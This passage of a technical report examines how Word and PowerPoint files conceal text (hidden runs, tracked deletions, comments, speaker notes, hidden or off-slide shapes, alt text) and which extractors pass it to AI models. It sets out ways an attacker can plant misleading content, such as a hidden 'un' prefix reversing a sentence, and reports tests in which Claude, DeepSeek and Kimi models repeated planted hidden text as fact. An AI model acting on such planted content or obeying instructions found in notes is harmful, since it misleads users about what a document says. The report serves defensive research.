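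Word also has an older feature, the frame, which positions an ordinary paragraph by coordinates stored as a paragraph property (`w:framePr`). The paragraph stays in the body text, so python-docx should return it even when the frame is off the page, although it misses an off-page text box. The published counts don't list frames separately, so a developer would have to test one to be sure.

### Collapsed headings

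Word can collapse the text beneath a heading, so the reader sees only the heading with a small triangle beside it. An author can make a heading start out collapsed by ticking a box in the Paragraph dialog. Word then adds a `w15:collapsed` element to the heading's properties and leaves the paragraphs beneath it unchanged, so they remain ordinary body text in the part of the file that every Word extractor reads.

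An extractor that reads the body in order should therefore return the folded text too, but neither study reports testing this. Liu and colleagues searched Microsoft's extensions to the standard, which include `w15:collapsed`, but they left it out of their final list of 21 constructions without explanation. The closest comparison is with collapsed rows in Excel, which seven of the eight spreadsheet tools they tested returned.

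Collapsed headings are probably less useful to an attacker than the other methods, because a triangle marks the hidden text and one click opens it. They could still mislead someone who skims a long report and then asks an assistant to summarise it, since the summary may draw on sections the person never opened. A filter should not simply delete collapsed text, because authors collapse appendices and background sections that they expect people to read.

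### A hidden prefix

Hidden text can be as short as the two letters "un" that Li placed before the word "authorized". In markup, such a sentence looks like this:

```
<w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">The transfer was </w:t></w:r>
<w:r>
  <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
  <w:t>un</w:t>
</w:r>
<w:r><w:t>authorized.</w:t></w:r>
```

If the letters "un" are formatted as hidden text, Word shows "The transfer was authorized," but python-docx joins the runs and returns "The transfer was unauthorized." Hidden text works better here than white text because Word closes the gap where the letters were, whereas white letters at normal size would leave a space about two letters wide before "authorized".

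Li used the trick in an audit report, gave markitdown's extraction to the three models from his certification test, and asked whether the auditors had found a data transfer authorized or unauthorized. All three models answered "unauthorized" in all ten trials, but answered "authorized" every time when given a clean copy. Seven more documents, which used the prefixes "un", "non", "dis" and "in", also misled the models.

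An extractor has to check each run for hidden formatting before joining it to its neighbours, because the joined text no longer shows which letters were visible on the page. Putting a space between runs instead would break up ordinary words, since nearly every Word document has some words split across runs.

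## Comments, tracked changes and deleted text in Word

Ordinary editing in Word can also leave hidden text in a file. If someone deletes a sentence while Track Changes is on, Word keeps it in the file so that a colleague can later accept or reject the deletion. Until then, the file holds both the old and new wording, and often comments about them. The wording an extractor passes on depends on how it handles tracked changes.

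### How Word stores a revision

Suppose a draft contract says "Payment is due within 30 days." One of the negotiators, A. Moreau, turns on Track Changes and replaces 30 with 60. Word saves the sentence like this:

```
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Payment is due within </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del w:id="1" w:author="A. Moreau" w:date="2026-03-02T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>30</w:delText></w:r>
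  </w:del>
  <w:ins w:id="2" w:author="A. Moreau" w:date="2026-03-02T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:t>60</w:t></w:r>
  </w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> days.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

The element `w:del` wraps deleted runs and `w:ins` wraps inserted ones, and both record an author and a time. If someone accepts the changes, Word permanently removes the deleted text and turns the inserted text into ordinary text. If someone rejects them, Word removes the inserted text and restores the deleted text.

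Tracked deletions go in `w:delText` elements instead of `w:t`. Anthropic gives Claude this rule in a *skill* for Word files, a set of written instructions and scripts. Smithery, a directory of such skills, hosts a copy. Because the element names differ, many extractors skip deleted text even if their developers never considered revisions. If an edit changes 30 to 60, a program that collects only `w:t` text returns 60 and skips 30.

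Moved text doesn't get this protection. When an author drags a paragraph to another place with tracking on, Word stores it twice, in `w:moveFrom` at the old position and `w:moveTo` at the new one. The old copy still uses `w:t`, so the same program returns the paragraph twice. The format doesn't require the two copies to match, so someone could edit the XML to put different text in the old copy.

When a whole paragraph is deleted, Word also flags its paragraph mark as deleted so that the paragraph merges into the next one. According to the Smithery copy, pandoc removes the deleted words but never merges the paragraphs. If the paragraph was a numbered clause, this leaves an empty item, and the clauses after it may have the wrong numbers.

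### What the markup views show

Word's Review tab offers four views of a document with tracked changes. The contract clause looks different in each:

| View | What the reader sees | Sign that something changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Markup | within 60 days | a line in the margin |
| All Markup | within 30 60 days, with 30 struck through and 60 underlined | coloured marks on the words |
| No Markup | within 60 days | none |
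| Original | within 30 days | none |

Microsoft made Simple Markup the default in Word 2013. That view hides the deleted figure, which is still in the file, and marks the change only with a line beside the paragraph. Clicking the line switches to All Markup. Some people work in No Markup because it is easier to read, and they may assume that nothing is hidden in the file. A separate menu can hide the marks for comments, for insertions and deletions, or for a single reviewer.

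A tracked deletion is riskier for an attacker than hidden-font text because it leaves a mark in the margin. But in a contract that has gone back and forth several times, most paragraphs have such a mark, and a reader is unlikely to check every one.

### How Word stores comments

Word keeps comments out of the body. Their text goes in word/comments.xml, and markers in the body show which words each comment refers to. A reply is simply another comment. Here a colleague questions Moreau's change and Moreau answers:

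```
<!-- word/comments.xml -->
<w:comment w:id="0" w:author="R. Okafor" ...>
  <w:p w14:paraId="00000A01"><w:r>
    <w:t>Finance has not agreed to 60 days.</w:t>
  </w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>
<w:comment w:id="1" w:author="A. Moreau" ...>
  <w:p w14:paraId="00000A02"><w:r>
    <w:t>They agreed this morning.</w:t>
  </w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>

<!-- word/commentsExtended.xml -->
<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="00000A01" w15:done="1"/>
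<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="00000A02" w15:paraIdParent="00000A01" w15:done="1"/>
```

The second part records that Moreau's comment is a reply to Okafor's (`w15:paraIdParent`) and that someone has marked the thread as resolved (`w15:done`). An extractor that opens only comments.xml gives the model both comments without the reply link or the resolved status. In a document with forty comments, objections that the parties settled months ago then look the same as open ones.

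The body markers also determine whether a person can see a comment. The Smithery copy warns Claude that a comment without markers exists in the file but isn't visible. An extractor that reads comments.xml directly would return such a comment, but one that finds comments through the markers would miss it.

### Five readings of one clause

An extractor can give a model the contract clause in at least five ways:

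| What the model receives | How the extractor got there |
|---|---|
| Payment is due within 60 days. | kept the insertion and dropped the deletion |
| Payment is due within 30 days. | kept the deletion and dropped the insertion |
| Payment is due within days. | dropped both |
| Payment is due within 3060 days. | stripped the XML tags and kept all the text |
| Payment is due within 30 (deleted by A. Moreau) 60 (inserted by A. Moreau) days. | reported the revisions as revisions |

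The version with 60 is the natural default because it matches what a reader sees in Simple Markup. But it can mislead, since the other party may not have agreed to the change. Only the labelled version shows that the figure is under negotiation.

The version with no figure is obviously broken, but a dropped insertion can also reverse a sentence unnoticed, as a dropped text box can. If a lawyer inserts "not" into "The supplier is liable for delays" with tracking on, an extractor that drops insertions still gives the model the original sentence. An attacker could do this deliberately without hiding any text, since "not" is visible on the page.

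### What the extractors do

Li lists tracked insertions among the visible content that Word extractors drop, but he doesn't say which tools drop them. The source code of python-docx shows one way this happens. The library builds a paragraph's text from the runs and hyperlinks directly beneath the paragraph, but tracked changes put an extra element, `w:ins` or `w:del`, between the paragraph and the run. If a tracked change replaces one number in a clause with another, python-docx skips both and returns the clause without a number. If someone inserted a whole paragraph with tracking on, python-docx returns an empty one.

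This fault could affect many applications, since python-docx was the most common default library for Word files in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Unless an application's own code looks inside `w:ins`, a user who uploads a heavily revised contract may get answers based on text that lacks every new clause. Since version 1.2, python-docx can also read comments, but developers have to request them separately from the paragraphs.

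Mammoth, a library that converts Word files to HTML, keeps the contents of `w:ins` and ignores `w:del`, so it returns 60. It leaves comments out unless the developer adds a rule for displaying them. Markitdown uses mammoth to read Word files and inherits these defaults.

Pandoc lets the developer choose. According to Pandoc's *Reader options*, the setting `--track-changes` takes three values. The default, `accept`, applies all insertions and deletions, and `reject` ignores them. Both leave comments out. The third value, `all`, keeps everything and labels it. For the contract clause, it produces this:

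```
Payment is due within
[30]{.deletion author="A. Moreau" date="2026-03-02T10:15:00Z"}[60]{.insertion author="A. Moreau" date="2026-03-02T10:15:00Z"}
days.
```

These labels leave out some details a reviewer would want. One of pandoc's test files, published on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, contains a comment and a reply. Pandoc prints them one after the other, each with its author and time, but doesn't mark the reply as a reply or show whether anyone has resolved the thread.

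Apache Tika has separate settings for extracting deleted text and the old copy of moved text, and both are off by default. The setting for deleted text works only with Tika's optional streaming parser for Word files. Tika does include comments by default, placing each one next to its paragraph with the author's name. Docx2python returns comments in a separate list that gives the passage, author, date and comment text. Developers who need to know how docx2python treats tracked edits can test it on a file like the contract clause.

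By default, few of these tools would give a model deleted text. The catalogue by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this, since none of its eight Word constructions relies on a tracked change or a comment. But the defaults protect only applications that keep them, and a developer building an assistant to help with contract negotiations has a good reason to turn on pandoc's `all` setting.

### What the products document

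Microsoft documents that Copilot in Word can read comments and tracked changes. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced a preview for legal, finance and compliance staff in April. One of her example prompts asks Copilot to summarise all unresolved tracked changes and comments at the top of the document. In June, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that these features would reach all eligible customers by early July. Copilot can also summarise comments without a specially written prompt. Microsoft's *Catch up on a summary of document comments* (2025) describes a Discussion tab at the top of a document in Word for the web that summarises open comments.

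Microsoft's pages conflict on whether Copilot can edit comments. *Edit with Copilot in Word*, as it stood in September 2026, says that the editing mode cannot add or modify comments, or accept or reject tracked changes. The June notice says that Copilot can create, reply to and manage comments. The support page may be out of date. The conflict concerns only editing, and the support page doesn't rule out Copilot reading comments and tracked changes.

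None of these pages explains whether an ordinary request, such as "summarise this document", gives the model deleted sentences and old comments along with the body, or only the current text. Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* says that Copilot "takes the entire document into account", but it doesn't say whether that includes deleted text. Microsoft's pages also don't describe how Copilot labels a deletion for the model.

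Google (2026) announced in July that Gemini in Google Docs can summarise comment threads, list unresolved issues, draft replies and suggest edits based on reviewers' feedback. A user can ask for all the comments from one person, so Gemini evidently receives commenters' names. The announcement and Google's help page on the feature cover only comments, and don't specify whether Gemini reads pending suggestions, the Google Docs equivalent of tracked changes.

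Anthropic's skill gives the most precise answer, but published copies of it differ. The Smithery copy has Claude convert a Word file to Markdown with pandoc and sets no option for tracked changes. With pandoc's default, Claude would get the 60 but not the 30 or any comments. Another copy, Anthropic's *docx skill*, uses pandoc with `--track-changes=all` and directs Claude to the raw XML for comments. Under those instructions, Claude would get both figures with their labels. It isn't clear which version is newer, or which one Claude's own app uses. Claude also runs the commands itself, so it can read more than the skill specifies, such as the XML if a user asks what changed.

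Li describes the step that extracts text from uploaded files as undocumented for ChatGPT and the other chat assistants he tested. A user who wants to know whether ChatGPT reads deleted text or comments has to upload a test file.

### Why an assistant can't simply drop revisions and comments

An application could accept every change and delete every comment before the model sees the file. That would keep text planted in old deletions and comments from reaching the model, which would read roughly what a person sees in No Markup view. But it would also disable the features that Microsoft and Google now advertise. A lawyer who wants to know what the other side changed in a contract, or an editor who wants a list of unanswered objections, needs the text that this step removes.

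An assistant could instead send the model the accepted text for ordinary questions, and add revisions and comments only when the user asks about them. Each would need a label giving its type (insertion, deletion or comment), author and status. The model can't distinguish Okafor's settled objection from an open one without the status, and may report the 30 days as a current term if the type is missing.

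Labels don't solve the problem of hidden instructions, because a comment is often an instruction. Google's example prompt asks Gemini to rewrite an introduction "to address Roberta's feedback", so the user wants the model to do what a comment says. In Google Docs, people who can comment but not edit can write such feedback. If an editor then asks Gemini to act on it, the commenter influences text they couldn't change themselves. Gemini proposes its edits for the user to approve, which gives the editor a chance to notice unwanted changes. Microsoft warns that Edit with Copilot changes the document directly, although the user can undo the changes.

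The author's name on a comment or tracked change also proves little in a Word file. Google Docs ties a new comment to the account that wrote it, but a .docx stores the author as ordinary text in `w:author`, and anyone who edits the XML can type any name there. Pandoc's documentation suggests using the `all` setting to accept changes only from a certain reviewer. A company that did this with outside files would also accept changes from anyone who had typed that reviewer's name.

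## Speaker notes, hidden slides and off-slide objects in PowerPoint

PowerPoint speaker notes are meant for the presenter, as Word comments are meant for editors, and the audience sees neither. An author can also hide a slide or shape, move a shape off the slide, or cover it with another shape, and the text stays in the file. Text extractors return most of this text. Extracting text placed outside the slide is hard to justify, but the notes may contain most of what the speaker has to say.

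### Speaker notes

PowerPoint stores each slide's notes in a part such as ppt/notesSlides/notesSlide1.xml. The notes sit in a shape, as text on a slide does:

```
<p:notes ...>
  ...
  <p:sp>
    <p:nvSpPr>
      ...
      <p:nvPr><p:ph type="body" idx="1"/></p:nvPr>
    </p:nvSpPr>
    ...
    <a:t>Ask who has visited the garden.</a:t>
    ...
  </p:sp>
</p:notes>
```

A `p:ph` element with the type "body" marks the shape that holds the notes, but the same part can contain other shapes. If an author adds a text box in Notes Page view, PowerPoint prints it on the notes page but doesn't show it in the notes pane under the slide. A program that collects every `a:t` in the part also returns the text in that box, so a reader who checks the notes pane can still miss text that the model receives.

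Whether notes count as hidden depends on who is looking. During a talk, PowerPoint can show them on the presenter's screen while the audience sees only the slide. A colleague who opens the file to edit it can read them if the notes pane is open. Someone who receives the slides as a PDF usually gets no notes. Li counts notes as unseen but acknowledges that other Office views may show them.

Notes are also common. Li found notes containing text in 220 of 312 presentations (71%). His sample came from government collections, so company presentations may differ. Still, a filter that warned about every file with notes would probably warn about most files, and users would soon ignore it.

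### Hidden slides

An author can right-click a slide and choose Hide Slide. PowerPoint then adds one attribute to the slide's outermost tag:

```
<!-- ppt/slides/slide7.xml -->
<p:sld show="0" ...>
  ...
  <a:t>The garden has a pond.</a:t>
  ...
</p:sld>
```

If slide 7 is hidden, the slide show skips it, but the editing window still displays it with a dimmed thumbnail and a line through its number. Presenters often hide backup slides they expect to need only if someone asks a question, and can jump to one during the talk by typing its number.

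ppt/presentation.xml lists slide 7 like any other slide, so a program that goes through the list will read it. The program has to check `show` in the slide's own part to learn that the slide is hidden. Li found hidden slides with text in only four of his 312 presentations. A warning about hidden slides would therefore be rare enough for a user to act on, unlike a warning about notes.

### Hidden shapes

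PowerPoint's Selection Pane lists every object on a slide and has an eye icon beside each one. Clicking the icon hides the object and sets a flag in the shape's properties:

```
<p:sp>
  <p:nvSpPr>
    <p:cNvPr id="4" name="TextBox 3" hidden="1"/>
    ...
  </p:nvSpPr>
  ...
  <a:t>The garden has a pond.</a:t>
  ...
</p:sp>
```

A hidden shape disappears from the slide show and the editing window, and only its name remains in the Selection Pane. This makes it a better hiding place than a hidden slide, whose thumbnail anyone editing the file can see. An author can also hide a group of shapes with a single flag on the group, so a program has to check each shape and any groups that contain it.

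A shape's name is another hidden channel. PowerPoint assigns names such as "TextBox 3" automatically, but an author can replace them with sentences. Li lists shape names among the unseen text that markitdown returns.

Liu and colleagues used a structural rule to search 263 public presentations for hidden shapes and found them in fewer than 2%. They regard a hidden shape as a useful warning sign because it is rare, although it doesn't prove bad intent. Designers hide shapes while they work on the ones underneath and sometimes forget to make them visible again.

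### Shapes outside the slide

A slide has a fixed size, but a shape's coordinates can place it outside the slide. While someone is editing, PowerPoint draws the shape in the grey area around the slide, provided the window shows enough of that area. The shape does not appear in the slide show.

Both measurements are in the file, in the units that Word uses for text boxes, 914,400 to the inch:

```
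<!-- ppt/presentation.xml -->
<p:sldSz cx="12192000" cy="6858000"/>

<!-- ppt/slides/slide1.xml -->
<a:xfrm>
  <a:off x="12649200" y="914400"/>
  <a:ext cx="2743200" cy="457200"/>
</a:xfrm>
```

The slide is 13.33 inches wide and 7.5 inches high, the usual widescreen size. The shape's top left corner is 13.83 inches from the slide's left edge and 1 inch from its top. The shape is 3 inches wide and half an inch high. Some part of a shape lies on the slide only if it meets all four of these conditions:

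| Condition | This shape, in inches | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Its left edge is left of the slide's right edge | 13.83 < 13.33 | no |
| Its right edge is right of the slide's left edge | 16.83 > 0 | yes |
| Its top edge is above the slide's bottom edge | 1 < 7.5 | yes |
| Its bottom edge is below the slide's top edge | 1.5 > 0 | yes |

The shape begins half an inch beyond the right edge of the slide, so it fails the first condition and the audience sees none of it.

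To detect off-slide objects, a program has to read the slide size from each file. A box that starts 11 inches from the left is on a widescreen slide but off an older 4:3 slide, which is only 10 inches wide.

Even with the right size, the test can go wrong in several ways. For example, a 3-inch box that starts 2.5 inches to the left of the slide passes because its last half-inch overlaps the slide, but a left-aligned sentence two inches long in that box would be entirely off the slide.

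Rotation can also move a box off the slide. PowerPoint saves a box's unrotated position, then turns the box about its centre. A box 6 inches wide and half an inch high that starts 5 inches left of the slide reaches 1 inch onto it before rotation. Its centre is 2 inches left of the slide, so after a quarter turn the box runs from 2.25 to 1.75 inches left of the slide, and the audience can't see it.

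A shape inside a group is positioned in the group's own coordinates. Its offset may be 1 inch, which looks safe, while the group starts 13.83 inches from the slide's left edge. If the group's internal coordinates begin at zero and it applies no scaling, the shape really starts at 14.83 inches. A title or text placeholder may have no coordinates in the slide and instead inherit its position from the slide's layout. An attacker could put the off-slide position in the layout, where a program that reads only the slide would miss it.

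An animation can cause the opposite mistake. An author may place a picture or caption outside the slide and have it move into view on a click, so the audience sees it even though its coordinates are off the slide.

Li found text outside the slide in 15 of 312 presentations (5%). Much of it is probably leftover material, since dragging a box off the slide is an easy way to set it aside. A model that receives this text may report an abandoned figure as current, even if nobody meant to deceive.

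An off-slide box's position can also affect where its text appears in the model's input. A box above the slide's top edge has a negative vertical offset, and markitdown sorts boxes from top to bottom, so it should return that box's text before the slide's title.

### Covered text

An author can also leave a text box on the slide and put a filled rectangle over it. PowerPoint draws shapes in the order in which the file lists them, so the later one covers the earlier one:

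```
<p:spTree>
  <p:sp> ... <a:t>The garden has a pond.</a:t> ... </p:sp>
  <p:sp> ... filled rectangle, same position and size ... </p:sp>
</p:spTree>
```

When a rectangle covers text on a slide, neither shape needs a hidden flag or an off-slide position. To detect the covered text, a program would have to compare the shapes' positions, check their stacking order and confirm that the rectangle is opaque. Text under a picture is even harder to detect because parts of the picture may be transparent.

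Neither study reports which extractors return covered text. Extractors that return shapes flagged as hidden are unlikely to check whether one shape covers another, so most would probably return the covered sentence.

Rendering slides as images doesn't always give a clear answer either. Li rendered 26 slide layouts in both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a model read the text from each image. The results agreed for 25 layouts. In the other, two boxes overlapped completely, and one program drew them illegibly.

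Teachers also hide answers behind a rectangle that disappears when they click. An extractor that deleted all covered text would remove those answers, even though the class eventually sees them.

### Masters, layouts and collapsed sections

A slide master holds the design that many slides share, and a layout is a variation on it, such as a title page or a two-column page. An ordinary text box on a master, such as one containing a company name, appears on every slide that uses that master unless the author has turned off background graphics for that slide or layout. The prompt text in a master's placeholders, such as "Click to edit Master title style", never appears in the slide show.

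Li counts master text among the channels people don't see. This is true of placeholder prompts and of text on layouts that no slide uses, but not of a company name that appears on the slides. To tell them apart, a program would have to follow the links from each slide to its layout and master, then check the background setting. Li left masters out of his prevalence figures because they normally hold template text.

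Sections are groups of slides with a heading in the thumbnail panel. The file keeps them in a list in ppt/presentation.xml:

```
<p14:section name="Appendix" id="{...}">
  <p14:sldIdLst>
    <p14:sldId id="264"/>
    <p14:sldId id="265"/>
  </p14:sldIdLst>
</p14:section>
```

A reader who collapses the Appendix section sees its heading but not its two thumbnails. The two slides still play in the slide show. The section entry has no setting for whether the section is collapsed, and a program that reads the slides one by one should return them all. Neither study reports testing this. Collapsing a section hides its slides poorly because one click opens it, but a person scrolling quickly through a long file may still miss them.

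The hiding places therefore depend heavily on which window the reader has open:

| Text | In the slide show | In the editing window |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker notes | absent from the audience's screen | in the notes pane, if open |
| Hidden slide | skipped | dimmed thumbnail, readable when selected |
| Hidden shape | absent | absent |
| Off-slide shape | absent | in the grey area around the slide |
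| Covered text | absent unless an animation reveals it | absent until someone moves the cover |
| Text on an unused layout | absent | absent unless someone opens Slide Master view |
| Slide in a collapsed section | shown | thumbnail folded away |

Li used the slide show to judge whether content was hidden, while Liu and colleagues used the editing window. This probably explains most of the gap between their PowerPoint counts.

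### What the extractors return

The table below combines the two sets of results. Its last column draws on Liu and colleagues' survey of default libraries. They list all of a project's Office libraries together, so the column includes only the one that reads PowerPoint files.

| Tool | Unseen PowerPoint channels returned, of 10 (Li) | Returned the hidden shape (Liu and colleagues) | Projects likely to use it for PowerPoint by default |
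|---|---|---|---|
| markitdown | 9 | yes | AutoGen, GraphRAG, PrivateGPT, Onyx |
| Apache Tika | 8 | yes | txtai |
| python-pptx | 7 | yes | LangChain, LlamaIndex, Haystack, RAGFlow, R2R |
| Unstructured | 5 | yes | Dify, Embedchain, Kotaemon, Quivr |
| Docling | 4 | yes | none |
| LibreOffice | not tested | no | none |

Nine of the sixteen projects rely on markitdown or python-pptx. None uses Docling, which returned the fewest unseen channels. For CrewAI and Verba, the survey lists no library that reads PowerPoint.

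Markitdown, Unstructured and Docling all open PowerPoint files with python-pptx, so the gap between nine channels and four comes largely from the code each tool adds on top of it. Python-pptx exposes slides, shapes and notes as separate objects, so an application built directly on it can leave out the notes by not requesting them, or skip hidden slides by checking the `show` attribute. The count of seven comes from Li's test, and an application's own code may pass on fewer channels.

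Li gives each tool's total but names the channels only for markitdown. These channels include off-slide text, hidden slides, notes, image descriptions, shape names and masters. A developer who chose Docling for its low total would still need to test it, because Liu and colleagues found that it returns hidden shapes.

According to Liu and colleagues, Claude's chat app reads PowerPoint files with markitdown, the extractor used in Anthropic's published skill. They tested three Claude models of different sizes through the app, and all three reported text from a hidden shape as if it were part of the document.

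The tools lost little visible text from slides. Li found one such loss, in the compatibility wrappers that Word files also use. PowerPoint displays the wrapper's version for newer software, but only Tika, of the five tools, returned that version's text. PowerPoint uses these wrappers for text boxes that contain equations, so a model may miss a formula and the sentence around it.

### Should an assistant read the notes?

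Many speakers put a few words on the slide and the explanation in the notes. An assistant that read only the slides would give a thin summary of such a talk and couldn't help the speaker rehearse or shorten the script. Notes are a normal, documented feature with their own pane, and dropping them would remove text from most presentations.

According to Microsoft's *Add speaker notes to your presentations using Copilot*, Copilot can also generate speaker notes for one slide or the whole presentation, and the user then keeps or discards them. A user who keeps the notes and later asks Copilot to shorten them will expect it to read them.

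One argument against having an assistant read speaker notes is that some people never see them, such as a client who reviews the presentation as a PDF. The assistant's summary of the original file can then include a claim that the client can't find in the PDF. An attacker could plant such a claim in the notes. An honest speaker's notes may also contain a private remark about the client, or a price the speaker planned to mention only if asked, and an assistant could repeat it to the client.

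Speaker notes also often contain instructions. Speakers normally write things like "Skip this slide if time is short" and "don't mention the delay", and both look like directions to a model. Filtering commands out of notes would damage many legitimate files, but a model that followed them might leave the delay out of its summary even with no attacker involved.

Whether an assistant should use the speaker notes depends on who is asking. Speakers who ask for help with their own talk need the notes. Someone who received the file by email and asks what the slides say probably wants the slides, with any claim that appears only in the notes labeled. An assistant can support both if its extractor keeps the notes separate and labels them with the slide number. Liu and colleagues suggest similar labels for text from channels that readers don't see, so that a model can give it less weight, but they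 haven't built or tested them.

The argument for reading notes doesn't apply to other hidden content. A hidden slide may be a useful backup, so an assistant could include it with a label. An author who hides a shape or places a box outside the slide has usually removed its text from the presentation, so omitting it would rarely harm a summary. The main exceptions are objects that an animation brings into view.

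### What Microsoft and Google document

Neither company's help pages make clear whether its assistant reads notes when a user asks for a summary. Microsoft's *Summarize your presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* states that Copilot "can read through the presentation" and summarise up to about 40,000 words. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions about Copilot in PowerPoint* describes answers "based on the content in a presentation". Neither page specifies what that content includes or mentions notes, hidden slides or off-slide text in connection with summaries.

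Copilot may work mainly from text. Microsoft gives the limit in words and tells users who want to ask about a picture or chart to paste the image into the prompt, which would seem unnecessary if Copilot routinely received an image of every slide. Text outside the slide is more likely to reach a model through text extraction than through an image, but Microsoft doesn't explain the process, so this remains an inference.

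Copilot's summaries include references to where in the presentation the information came from. A reader who follows a reference and can't find the claim on the slide has reason to check the notes and the Selection Pane. Microsoft doesn't explain how Copilot cites text in either place.

Google says that when a user opens a presentation that has text, the Gemini side panel in Google Slides contains a summary. If Gemini reads the speaker notes for this summary, a hidden instruction in them could reach the model before the user has asked anything. Google's help page doesn't mention speaker notes or skipped slides (Google's term for hidden slides).

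Users can also refer Gemini to other Google Drive files while they write a slide. Google's Sources button shows which files Gemini used. Google doesn't describe the button as showing which slide or notes page a sentence came from, so a user may know which presentation a false claim came from and still not find the claim in it.

A user can test either assistant with a harmless presentation that has a different sentence in each place, for example one about a pond in the notes, one about a clock on a hidden slide and one about a café in a box outside the slide. The user then asks for a list of every fact in the presentation, which should show which sentences the assistant received. A sentence missing from the list is weaker evidence, because the model may have received it and left it out.

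## Image descriptions and the conflict with accessibility

Pictures in Word and PowerPoint can carry a written description, called alternative text or alt text, for people who can't see them. Screen readers, which read text aloud for blind people, include this description when they reach the picture. Alt text is hidden from sighted readers, but people who can't see the picture have no other way to learn what it shows. A filter that deletes alt text to stop an attack therefore also harms them.

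### Where the descriptions are stored

Word and PowerPoint keep a picture's description in an attribute called `descr`. Word tables have elements of their own:

```
<!-- picture in Word -->
<wp:inline>
  ...
  <wp:docPr id="3" name="Picture 2" title="Reading room"
            descr="A long table under a window."/>
  ...
</wp:inline>

<!-- table in Word -->
<w:tbl>
  <w:tblPr>
    <w:tblCaption w:val="Opening hours"/>
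    <w:tblDescription w:val="Hours for the library and the café."/>
  </w:tblPr>
  ...
</w:tbl>

<!-- picture in PowerPoint -->
<p:cNvPr id="4" name="Picture 3" descr="A long table under a window."/>
```

The OOXML standard, as quoted in Microsoft's *DocProperties Class*, provides `descr` for "assistive technologies or applications which do not display the current object". A text extractor is such an application, so a tool that returns the description is using the field for its intended purpose. The standard defines the value as an ordinary string with no stated maximum length, so the field can hold several paragraphs.

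The `title` attribute is a short heading for the description. According to *DrawingAlternativeText Class*, part of the documentation for GemBox's commercial library for Office files, someone can hear the title first and then decide whether to hear the description. Current versions of Word and PowerPoint show a single box for a picture's description, so a title from an older version, or one that somebody typed into the XML, may not appear there.

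PowerPoint uses the same attributes for objects other than pictures, including shapes, groups, connecting lines and the frames that hold tables and charts, according to Microsoft's *NonVisualDrawingProperties Class*. An attacker can therefore plant a description on any line or text box in a presentation, without needing a picture.

A picture in Word can have the same `hidden` attribute as a PowerPoint shape. An extractor that reads `descr` and ignores `hidden` would return the description of a picture that isn't on the page. Dropping that description would do little harm to accessibility, because sighted readers don't see the picture either.

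### Who writes them, and who checks them

Authors can type a description or have Office write one. Earlier versions of Word and PowerPoint captioned each picture automatically when an author inserted it, but the captions were sometimes generic, according to *Richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint, powered by generative AI* by Salma (2025), a product manager at Microsoft. For one chart, the old system produced "A line chart of revenue". The new one produced a description of revenue growth at several restaurant companies from 2014 to 2018, including a dip at Darden in 2015.

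Microsoft 365 on Windows now generates an image description only when the user asks for one, except on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. On those machines, according to Microsoft, Office offers a description under each new picture, and the author can choose Approve or Edit. Microsoft labels generated descriptions as possibly inaccurate and urges authors to review them.

Many ordinary files, especially older ones, probably contain machine-written image descriptions that nobody has read. A description that doesn't match its picture may therefore be an old captioning mistake rather than an attack.

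A sighted reviewer has little reason to check image descriptions. To read a picture's description in Word or PowerPoint, the reviewer selects the picture and opens Picture Format, then Alt Text. For a Word table, the description is on the Alt Text tab of the Table Properties dialog. Nothing on the page shows that either field has been filled in. Office's accessibility checker lists pictures that have no description, so planting a false one would remove that warning.

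### What extractors return

Of the nine Word tools that Liu and colleagues tested, only pandoc and markitdown returned picture descriptions, and only pandoc returned the description of a table.

The two kinds of description look different in the model's input. For a picture, pandoc and markitdown write an image link in Markdown, with the description in square brackets:

```
![A long table under a window.](media/image1.png)
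```

A model that can interpret Markdown can recognise the words in brackets as a picture's description. Pandoc doesn't mark table descriptions in this way. According to its change log on Hackage, the Word reader parses a table description as a simple caption. Captions normally appear on the page, so the model cannot tell that a person viewing the document never saw this one.

Only one tool in nine returned the table description, but four of the eleven AI interfaces that Liu and colleagues tested repeated a planted table description as fact. They were the web versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi, and Kimi's programming interface. All four matched pandoc 3.8.3 with Markdown output on every Word construction in the study. This doesn't prove that they run pandoc, although Anthropic's published skill names it. The same four also repeated planted picture descriptions, and at most one other interface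 did. Counting the tools that return a description can therefore understate the risk when a few popular products depend on the same tool.

Li also put a false vendor-approval claim in the alt text of a picture in his compliance report. The controlled test asked only about the certification in the hidden run, so it did not measure the effect of alt text alone.

Less is known about alt text in PowerPoint, which Liu and colleagues didn't include in their catalogue. Markitdown returned alt text in Li's test. It reads each picture's alt text from `descr` and puts it in an image link, with a file name based on the picture's name.

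Pandoc added PowerPoint as an input format in November 2025. According to its source code on Hackage, it reads `descr` as a picture's alt text and the picture's name as its title. Liu and colleagues ran pandoc only on Word files, so neither study measured how it handles picture descriptions in PowerPoint. Smaller libraries also extract these descriptions. For example, office_oxide adds them to the list where it collects text from ordinary shapes. A developer who uses Docling, Unstructured or Apache Tika would need to test with a marked picture whether it does the same.

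### Why an application can't simply delete them

The first success criterion (1.1.1) in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the web standards body W3C, requires non-text content to have a text alternative, such as alt text, that serves the same purpose. There are exceptions for cases such as decorative images. The criterion is at Level A, the lowest of the three levels, so a document must meet it to conform at any level.

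Some laws make the guidelines binding. In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their electronic content accessible. Its current standards apply the Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0 to documents as well as web pages. An agency that deleted the picture descriptions from a Word report before publishing it would violate Section 508.

If a mail filter strips image descriptions from incoming files, blind employees lose them. An application can avoid this by omitting the descriptions only from the text it sends to a model, which leaves the file unchanged so that screen readers can still read them.

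The second approach also has a drawback. An assistant that works from extracted text receives no pictures, so the description may be all it has about a chart. Without it, the assistant can't answer questions about the chart, and a blind user who asks one gets less information than a screen reader would have given. Sighted users also get a less complete summary.

Table descriptions are easier to do without than picture descriptions. Table cells are already text, so criterion 1.1.1 doesn't require a description, and a model that receives the cells can usually work out what the table contains. Table descriptions are also rare in ordinary Word files, so a filter could treat their presence as suspicious, which wouldn't work for picture descriptions because they are too common.

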